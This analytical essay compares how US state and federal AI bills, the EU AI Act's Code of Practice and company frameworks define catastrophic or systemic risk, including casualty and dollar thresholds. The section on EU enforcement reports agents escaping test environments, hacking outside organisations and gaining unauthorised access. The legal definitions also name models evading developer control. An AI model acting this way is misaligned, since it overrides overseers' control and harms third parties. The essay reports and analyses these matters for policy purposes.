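Under California's wording, the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be the only cause. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* contrasts this with earlier wording in the New York bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor". Under that earlier wording, a developer could have argued that a terrorist's use of its model was possible but far from probable, a defence for which California's wording leaves less room.

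The casualty condition is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so it requires at least 51 victims. Summaries often leave out the injured. The committee's synopsis of the September bill refers to more than 50 deaths, Gluck at one point gives the threshold as "50+ deaths", and OpenAI's summary of the law also omits injuries. The definitions do not specify what makes an injury serious or whether deaths and injuries add together, though on any natural reading 30 deaths and 30 serious injuries would be enough.

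The condition can also be met without casualties, by more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The property may be tangible or intangible, so stolen funds and destroyed data could count as well as wrecked buildings. A separate provision excludes "loss of value of equity". Without it, the condition would be very easy to meet, because a company worth $200 billion loses $1 billion in value when its share price falls by half a per cent.

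The harm must arise from "a single incident", which the statute does not define. If a model carried out 20 thefts of $100 million each over a month, the state would want to count them as one incident and the developer as 20. The July wording would have favoured the state, because it counted a scheme as a whole.

The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
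- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft for a human, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Human involvement has opposite effects in the weapons and cyberattack clauses. The weapons clause covers a model that helps someone else, and Gluck calls "expert-level" a relatively high standard for that help. In the cyberattack clause, meaningful human supervision takes a case out of the definition, unless the model also evades control.

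The statute then excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This last exclusion is likely to matter most.

This last exclusion tests marginal risk against an unusual baseline, which includes what an attacker could learn from textbooks and websites but not from a rival company's chatbot. If five companies' models all gave the same instructions for making a nerve agent, and no other source did, none of the companies could claim the exclusion. The exclusion also covers only information, so a developer could not claim it if a model carried out a published method of attack by itself.

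### What a catastrophic risk obliges a developer to do

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

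The definition also affects which employee reports are protected. The law protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who feared an accident with at most 30 victims and little property damage would need another ground for protection, such as a breach of the disclosure rules.

None of these duties by itself prevents a release. A developer could find a one in ten chance of a disaster with 60 deaths, publish an honest summary and still release the model. The law would prohibit the release only if the developer's own framework ruled it out, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's promise in its Frontier Governance Framework not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk may therefore be legally enforceable.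 But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer). The law does not require a similar review of its definition of catastrophic risk.

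### New York's ban on deployment

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act. That version defined critical harm as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so the harm figure had much the same function as in SB 1047.

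The ban in New York's original bill would have made the most difference to a developer that was honest about its risks. If a company's tests showed that its model gave novices real help in making a pathogen and that its safeguards failed one time in 20, California's law would require it to publish a summary of these results and follow its own framework. New York's original bill would also have required it to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, knowing that a court might later disagree. A duty to publish does little about a developer that is candid but reckless, which is a good argument for a ban. But this ban set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", and a company would have had to apply the word to kinds of disaster for which there is almost no record.

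Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with agreed amendments. These removed the ban and replaced New York's definition with one that Gluck found to be identical to California's. The ban seems to have been dropped mainly because the amendments brought the act into line with California's law, which had no such ban. A shared definition spares companies from having to assess the same model against two different definitions of catastrophe.

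The change also fits a wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) attributes partly to the controversy over SB 1047. It cites SB 53, the New York bill and one in Michigan as examples. After Newsom's veto, legislators had good reason to fear that a bill with a ban would fail.

The amendments to New York's law widened the range of disasters it covers and removed the most serious consequence of posing a risk of one. The amended law is still somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and the Attorney General can seek a court order as well as fines. Victims cannot sue under the act. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement it, whereas California relies on its legislature to update definitions.

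Illinois has since enacted a similar law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may now go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies.

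### The FRONTIER Act

Sponsors in Congress have adopted California's figure and attached heavier consequences to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an early draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, defined catastrophic risk without the state laws' requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The losses from 20 related thefts could therefore have counted together.

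Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill from the same legislative effort on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again requires a single incident. It otherwise follows California closely, with the same figures for casualties and property. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, so a human attacker who used a model to develop one would fall within the definition. It also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is "not publicly available", which could cover simpler help.

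The July version would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed independent organisation. The organisation would assess whether the developer achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, but it sets no numerical threshold for probability.

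Because of the severity figure, this comparison includes all of a model's benefits but only harms to more than 50 people or above $1 billion. If a model would probably enable 100 separate attacks that each injured 20 people, those 2,000 injuries would not count against it. An assessor might consider them anyway, but the definition does not require it.

A developer that fell short would have to explain in writing what it intended to do about the assessor's recommendations. The bill's fines for these developers, up to $1 million a day for each violation, are for failures such as denying the assessor access or not submitting a report, not for the shortfall itself. To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order after finding that its development, deployment or internal use presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

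"Imminent" is weaker here than it sounds, because the bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, so a model could arguably present one today even if nobody was likely to carry out an attack for years.

The FRONTIER Act would also use the figure to limit liability, but for assessors rather than developers. A licensed assessor would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialised in a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Read literally, this would protect the assessor after an incident with 60 casualties, but not after one with 40 casualties and property losses of $1 billion or less.

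### Anthropic's draft and the December bills

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or seriously hurt over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damages, the same scale of harm as in California's law. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the order, as Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. The harm figure helps decide what a developer must publish in California, whereas in this draft it would be a condition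 for blocking a release.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that some critics objected to the number itself, complaining that the proposal lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Neely, an adviser on AI governance, answers that setting a threshold for one government power does not declare smaller harms acceptable. He is right about that power, since other laws could still apply to a developer whose model injured 20 people. But the draft would also override some state AI laws, so the threshold might affect more than that one power.

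*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the broader criticism that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. The draft's imminence requirement supports this criticism, because the evidence available before a release is mostly about what a model can do and will rarely show that a particular attack is close. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since publishing its Advanced AI Framework in June.

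Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors without human help. This is one of the dangers that casualty figures measure poorly.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two proposals from early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None has become law. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

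Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to show that a model threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion before it could intervene. A licensing system keeps a model off the market until the developer satisfies the regulator, so the choice of severity threshold matters much less.

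The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Such liability can work without a severity threshold, because a single injured person can claim for a loss. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

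## Systemic risk in European law: a definition without a figure

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It uses a computing-power threshold to decide which models these duties cover. The Act doesn't define severity by a number of deaths or a sum of money, whereas American lawmakers settled on 50 casualties and $1 billion. Each company instead writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and defends them to a regulator.

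### What makes a risk systemic

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it.

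EU legislators attached no number to "significant" or "at scale". Unlike California, they also did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Suppose that thousands of employers use hiring tools built on one model, and the model ranks applicants with foreign surnames slightly lower. Nobody dies and no single employer does much damage, but the effect on fundamental rights across the market could be significant.

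The condition about capabilities narrows the definition considerably. If a much weaker model would discriminate in the same way, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and arguably isn't systemic, however many applicants lose out. On a literal reading, a risk could even stop counting as systemic as the most advanced models improve, even if the harm stayed the same.

### Why the presumption rests on computing power

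A regulator needs to know which models to watch before they cause harm, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore carries systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in New York's law. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, still includes it.

Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that such thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and associated risk. Developers usually know their total training compute in advance, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. A harm figure could not serve as the threshold, because applying it would require first estimating how much harm the model might do, which is the assessment that classification is supposed to trigger.

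The presumption can be wrong in both directions, and the Act allows for this. As the accounting firm EY (2025) points out, a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its high capabilities. The Commission then decides whether to accept the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A fixed threshold goes out of date, though. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led work on the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add capability tests or make the presumption easier to contest.

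### From a list of risks to a decision

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves the method open. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out one way to do it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

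A signatory begins by listing the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The signatory must also look for other risks, drawing on examples that include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power. To decide which of these are systemic, it checks them against the legal definition and considers six further characteristics. It asks whether the risk:

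- increases with the model's capabilities
- increases with the model's reach
- can materialise rapidly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond
- can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions
- is difficult or impossible to reverse, so that repair would take extraordinary effort, resources or time
- lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm

Samwald and colleagues call these characteristics "contributing" and assign them no weights. A risk can be systemic without having all six. The characteristics help a company decide which risks to list, but they have no fixed role in deciding how much of a listed risk is acceptable, so a company does not have to set a stricter limit for an irreversible harm than for a reversible one.

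For every risk on the list, the company writes scenarios, gathers outside evidence, tests the model and traces how its use could lead to harm. It then estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a distribution or a pair of words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. A company could describe a pathogen release in those two words, which is an approved format, but a reader could not tell whether "unlikely" meant one in 20 or one in 20,000.

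The company's framework must also include risk acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these are tiers based on model capabilities, and the company may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the company can use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. It must explain why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

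The company must also leave a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, tests may understate what it can do, and users may get round the safeguards. Suppose one tier begins where a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a new model scores just below it. A sensible margin would put the model in that tier anyway. The company would then need the matching safeguards and would have to judge the remaining risk, for which the Code sets no numerical limit.

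If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This rule is much stronger than California's duties to publish and report, but it takes effect only when the company itself finds a risk unacceptable or can foresee that it soon will.

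Writing the criteria down beforehand should make it harder for a company to reach a convenient answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this critical, because the company then cannot loosen its tolerance just before a release. The protection is more limited than it sounds, because a company can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and can revise it afterwards if it records how and why.

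### The scale that the drafters dropped

The drafters considered a common measure of severity early on. In late 2024 they proposed sorting dangerous capabilities into severity tiers, and asked the public what the tiers should be and whether a standard was emerging.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) went further by requiring companies to set, for every identified risk, a tier they would consider unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, companies would define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They would also follow any guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, including on how much risk was unacceptable.

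Neither of these versions tied its tiers to a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The drafters removed the common scale on which the AI Office could have set such a minimum. A later draft, as Lexis+ describes it, asked companies to define their own criteria and to separate acceptable tiers from unacceptable ones. The final Code no longer explicitly requires an unacceptable tier. It requires only a tier that the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier could meet this requirement by adding a higher one, provided it could still justify the risk as acceptable.

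The only harm figure in the final text is a placeholder. Its example of a numerical estimate is a table with "X-Y%" on one side and "X-Y EUR damage" on the other, for companies to replace with numbers.

The drafters probably put no figure in the definition for legal reasons. In a note to the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every company, including those that don't sign the code, and that some of the criteria might therefore belong in official guidelines. A voluntary code that set a minimum of 1,000 deaths would have narrowed a law that has no such minimum. The chairs also mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in their statement.

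That argument does not explain why the acceptance criteria lack a figure, since a number there would have limited risk without redefining it. The likelier reason is that no number had been agreed. The drafters did not object to numbers in general. They define one class of attacker that companies should consider in security planning as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million.

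### Serious incidents

A much lower bar applies once harm has happened. The Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Samwald and colleagues apply these categories to models and add serious cybersecurity breaches. The deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm.

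| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or its escape from secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

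These deadlines do not depend on the number of victims. One death is enough to require a report, and 500 deaths would not by themselves shorten the ten-day deadline. The order of the deadlines seems to reflect how quickly the authorities might need to act rather than how grave the harm is, because a failing grid or a stolen model can go on causing harm. A power failure that kills nobody, for example, must be reported sooner than a death.

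After an incident, a company may also have to reconsider whether a model's risk is acceptable. If the incident materially undermines the company's case for keeping the model on the market, the company has to update its report on the model. A near miss that harms no one can have the same effect.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The company sets the level of acceptable risk, and the AI Office can dispute it. The company must send the Office its framework and a detailed justification for each model, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. But the company doesn't need the Office's approval to release a model, and the justification is normally due only by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can let a company acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later if the company supplies an interim report.

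Until 2 August 2026 the Office could only engage with companies informally. It can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

These powers make some failings easier to prove than others. The Office can check whether a company installed the safeguards it promised for a given tier, and it can run its own tests to see whether the company placed its model in too low a tier. It would be harder to show that an honestly applied limit was too lenient, because the Act contains no figure to compare it with. But the Office sees every signatory's framework, so it could ask why one company tolerates a failure rate that its rivals reject.

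The first dispute is about containment, not where to set a limit. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

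As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing an investigation into each company and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

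The Act's research exemption may give the companies a defence, since both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Act, but people familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Code's duty to assess models throughout development would be hard to enforce before release, whatever limits a company has set.

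### The case for words and the case for numbers

The main advantage of a definition in words is that it covers harms that cause few deaths or financial losses. For example, a campaign of personalised messages could swing a national election without killing anyone, and an attack could shut down a country's payment system for a week without destroying property. The summer's hacks apparently fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, but they were evidence that two companies could not reliably contain their models, and a regulator would want to act on that evidence before a larger accident.

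The definition covers fundamental rights, but in practice companies have more freedom to leave them off their list of systemic risks than they have with weapons or cyberattacks. The second draft of the Code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. The final Code includes it only among the examples a company draws on when it looks for further risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* still names threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers must address.

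The argument against leaving out a figure is that a company can comply with criteria it sets itself. It picks the risk tiers, decides what safeguards each one needs and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's promise to keep risk within "acceptable levels" fits this procedure even though it gives no probability. Outsiders see less than the AI Office does, because companies need only publish summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

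Defenders of the Code can reply that companies must justify their choices to a regulator that can reject them, and that a number set too early might have been a bad one. That is reasonable if the AI Office is willing to challenge companies for setting lenient limits as well as for breaking their commitments, which it has not yet done publicly.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A definition in words determines which harms a company must consider. The EU could keep that definition and still set numerical limits for some of the listed risks, since deaths from a pathogen can be counted even if damage to democracy can't. The common scale in the second draft would have allowed this combination, with figures for biological attacks and descriptions for manipulation. The AI Office could still propose something similar in guidance.

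## How the figures were chosen

The EU's code does not set a harm figure. The companies and legislators that did set one have said very little about why they chose it. OpenAI has given a reason for wanting a high threshold, but not for putting it at thousands of people. In California, the committee that halved the casualty figure did not discuss the change when it explained its amendments. New York then adopted California's number.

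### OpenAI's reason for a high bar

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". A company has a limited number of people who can test models and build safeguards. If one procedure covered every harm that a chatbot might contribute to, those people would have to split their time between dangers as different as pathogens and phishing emails.

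This is a good reason to have a high threshold, but it would justify a threshold of 500 deaths or 50,000 about as well as one of thousands. OpenAI credits nobody for the severity figure, though it acknowledges other companies elsewhere in the document, noting, for example, that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the obvious candidate for the source, since it had already used both figures. But both companies may have drawn on ideas already common among the fairly small group of people who write about AI catastrophes, and without an acknowledgement, the match does not show that one borrowed from the other. Even if the figures did come from Anthropic, that would explain little about how they were chosen, because Anthropic described the scale of event it had in mind without deriving that scale from anything.

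OpenAI borrowed its newer threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion from California law. It designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", including California's, so any reason for the number 50 has to come from California.

### California's changes of number

The $500 million threshold in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, predates the version that reached the Assembly. An earlier text, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised, already used it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That text mentioned mass casualties only in connection with weapons, so a ransomware attack that shut down a group of hospitals and killed 200 patients would have had to meet the $500 million threshold to qualify.

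The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection fixed this in June 2024 by adding mass casualties to the cyberattack clause. The committee gave no basis for the $500 million figure. It called the situations in which the bill would ban a model "extreme cases", and a page supporting the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, referred to "extraordinary harms". These phrases show only that the figure was meant to be large.

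The committee examined other numbers in the bill much more closely. Under one provision, a company that retrained someone else's model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to bring a new model under the bill. The committee compared this with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples. It estimated that these examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, while GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion. The threshold looked far too high, so the committee proposed a way to revise it.

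The bill also adjusted the $500 million, a figure the committee had not explained, for inflation every year, rounded to the nearest $100. The $1 billion in SB 53 is fixed. With inflation at 3% a year, it would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller losses in real terms without being amended.

SB 53 doubled the money figure, which is more than a year of inflation can explain. In July 2025, when the casualty figure was still 100, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the definition a "high threshold" that captured "only the most dire situations". The committee linked the definition to a recommendation from experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto. They wanted legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. That recommendation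 helps explain why the bill listed expert help with weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, but it doesn't help in choosing between a threshold of 50, 100 or 1,000 people.

The change to 50 is in the same July document, in the text of the amendments that the committee had agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. The committee discussed the other main amendments at length, including audits, faster reporting of emergencies and the disclosure of capability thresholds. It cited a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month as the source for a new revenue threshold of $100 million. It did not mention the new casualty figure in this discussion.

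The closest the committee came to giving a reason for halving the casualty figure was its general remark that the amendments would "tighten and strengthen" the bill, which a lower figure does. The amended text follows a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", but it includes the major amendments as well, so that description is weak evidence that the committee thought the halving trivial.

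The casualty figure was halved in July, along with amendments that mostly made the bill stricter, and most of the narrowing of the definition came later. This order makes it less likely, though still possible, that Wiener got the lower number in exchange for giving business groups a narrower definition. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns, and the casualty figure was not among them.

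### New York's reason for matching California

Before New York's legislature passed its bill, the bill already had thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Nathan Labenz described those figures, though he mentioned only deaths, when he interviewed the bill's sponsor, Assembly Member Alex Bores, on his AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution (*The RAISE Act*). California's July bill had almost the same figures. One state may have copied the other, or the same advocates may have suggested the figures to both. When the Californian committee compared the two bills, it said that they defined the risks similarly but did not comment on the numbers.

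New York's later move from 100 to 50 is easier to understand, because the state adopted the rest of California's definition at the same time. Bores gave a general argument for matching other states' rules when he told The Cognitive Revolution about his earlier bill on who owns inventions that employees make in their own time. He said he had copied a Californian rule exactly, because companies particularly dislike having different rules in different states. Technology companies supported the bill even though it restricted them.

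That is a sensible reason to use California's number, but it would be equally sensible if the number were 100 or 500. New York's choice of 50 therefore depends on California's, and the committee there did not explain why the number was 50.

### Older definitions of catastrophe

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes a way to assess companies' policies, defines catastrophic risks as those that can result in 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs. Unusually, it documents where its figure came from, citing Anthropic's 2023 policy and *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by Shevlane and colleagues. It also concedes that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary".

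Even here, the borrowing is loose and extends only to a rough idea of scale. If Anthropic's figures begin at 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, the rubric's threshold for deaths is five times as high and its monetary threshold is half as high.

The Frontier Model Forum describes large-scale economic damage as "tens of billions of dollars", about a tenth of the figure its member OpenAI was using at the time. This is closer to the threshold in the UK government's National Risk Register, which, according to the Forum, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The register could plausibly have influenced the Forum's figure, since both appear in the same short report, but the Forum cites it only as an example of how governments define severe risks.

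California's casualty threshold is a twentieth of the UK's, and it counts injuries as well as deaths. The state has a little over half the UK's population, so scaling the UK's threshold to its size would give roughly 570 deaths, still more than ten times the number in California's law. But the UK uses the register to rank dangers to the whole country, while California uses its definition mainly to decide what companies must assess and report, so its threshold can reasonably be far below the level of a national emergency.

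America's Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) defines a catastrophic incident without using numbers. As quoted by the Forum, the definition requires "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" that severely affect such things as the economy, national morale or the functions of government. A collision between two full coaches could seriously injure 51 people, and nobody would think it met this description. FEMA's definition is vague, but it suggests how a number could be justified. A legislature could, for example, estimate how many casualties would overwhelm a state's hospitals and set its threshold there.

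Philosophers who study threats to humanity use "catastrophic" for much larger events. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe, and that one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not. They left the range in between vague. An event exactly at the rubric's threshold for deaths would therefore not count, and California's threshold is 200,000 times lower than their figure of 10 million. Anthropic's current "plain meaning" of catastrophic risk is much closer to this usage than to that of the American laws.

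### The price of a life in each pair

Most of these definitions pair a number of people with a sum of money, and either is enough to meet the threshold. Dividing the sum of money by the number of people gives an implied exchange rate between the two. The table again uses the lowest value for each vague figure, so "tens of billions" is entered as 20 billion.

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
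|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, final versions | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| The same two bills in mid-2025 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | 10,000 killed | $100 billion | $10 million |
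| UK National Risk Register | 1,000 killed | £20 billion | £20 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, lower limit for a clear case | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | $1 million |

These figures can be compared with the value of a statistical life, a standard figure that US government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It reflects how much people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $132 to reduce their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used that value for 2023, and other federal agencies have used similar values.

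At $13.2 million per life, $1 billion is equivalent to about 76 deaths. California's legislators moved from a figure somewhat above that, 100 deaths ($1.32 billion), to one somewhat below it, 50 deaths ($660 million), although there is no sign that they made this calculation. The rubric's two figures are also fairly close, since 10,000 deaths would be worth $132 billion. OpenAI's are far apart, since its 2,000 people would be worth about $26 billion and its monetary threshold is nearly eight times that amount.

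OpenAI's definition and the American laws count a serious injury the same as a death, but agencies give injuries a lower value, so the definition doesn't show that OpenAI values a life at $100 million. If a serious injury is worth a tenth of a life, an incident with ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be equivalent to about 14 deaths, worth around $186 million. That incident would still meet California's threshold, and the implied rate would be about $71 million per life rather than $20 million.

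OpenAI also counts economic damage, while California counts property losses. A given sum is easier to reach in economic damage than in property losses, so the gap between OpenAI's two figures is probably smaller than it looks.

A more basic problem is that the definitions list casualties and monetary damage as alternatives, not as equivalent harms. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would meet neither half of California's test. By the government's method, it would cost society about $1.4 billion, twice as much as an incident that killed 51 people and damaged nothing. If legislators had intended an exchange rate, they would presumably have let the two kinds of harm add up. They more likely wanted one test for attacks on people and another for attacks on computer systems and property, and picked a round number for each.

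### Whether any round number will do

Perhaps nobody gave reasons because the exact number hardly matters. In most of these documents, the figure defines which dangers a company has to consider, and the worst of those dangers, such as a pandemic pathogen, would exceed any of the proposed thresholds, whether 50 deaths or 5,000. Someone also has to draw the line somewhere, and no calculation could show that 50 is right and 60 is wrong. On this view, having a shared number matters more than its exact value, which is roughly Bores's argument for copying California.

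The objection is that the scope of a law or policy determines what companies report and study. How much the threshold affects that scope depends on the danger. Suppose that for some type of attack, doubling the death toll halves the number of attacks that reach it. Lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 then doubles the number of attacks that count, and lowering it from 2,000 to 50 multiplies the number by 40. For a danger that would kill either almost nobody or millions, neither change would make much difference.

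The reporting requirement is the best support for the objection. Suppose a customer uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent that kills or seriously injures 80 people. Nobody has stolen the model, and it has neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. Under the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's definition of a critical safety incident, the developer would have to report the attack because a catastrophic risk had come about. With a threshold of 100 instead of 50, the developer could have argued that it had nothing to report. Halving the threshold therefore probably extended the law to some real disasters.

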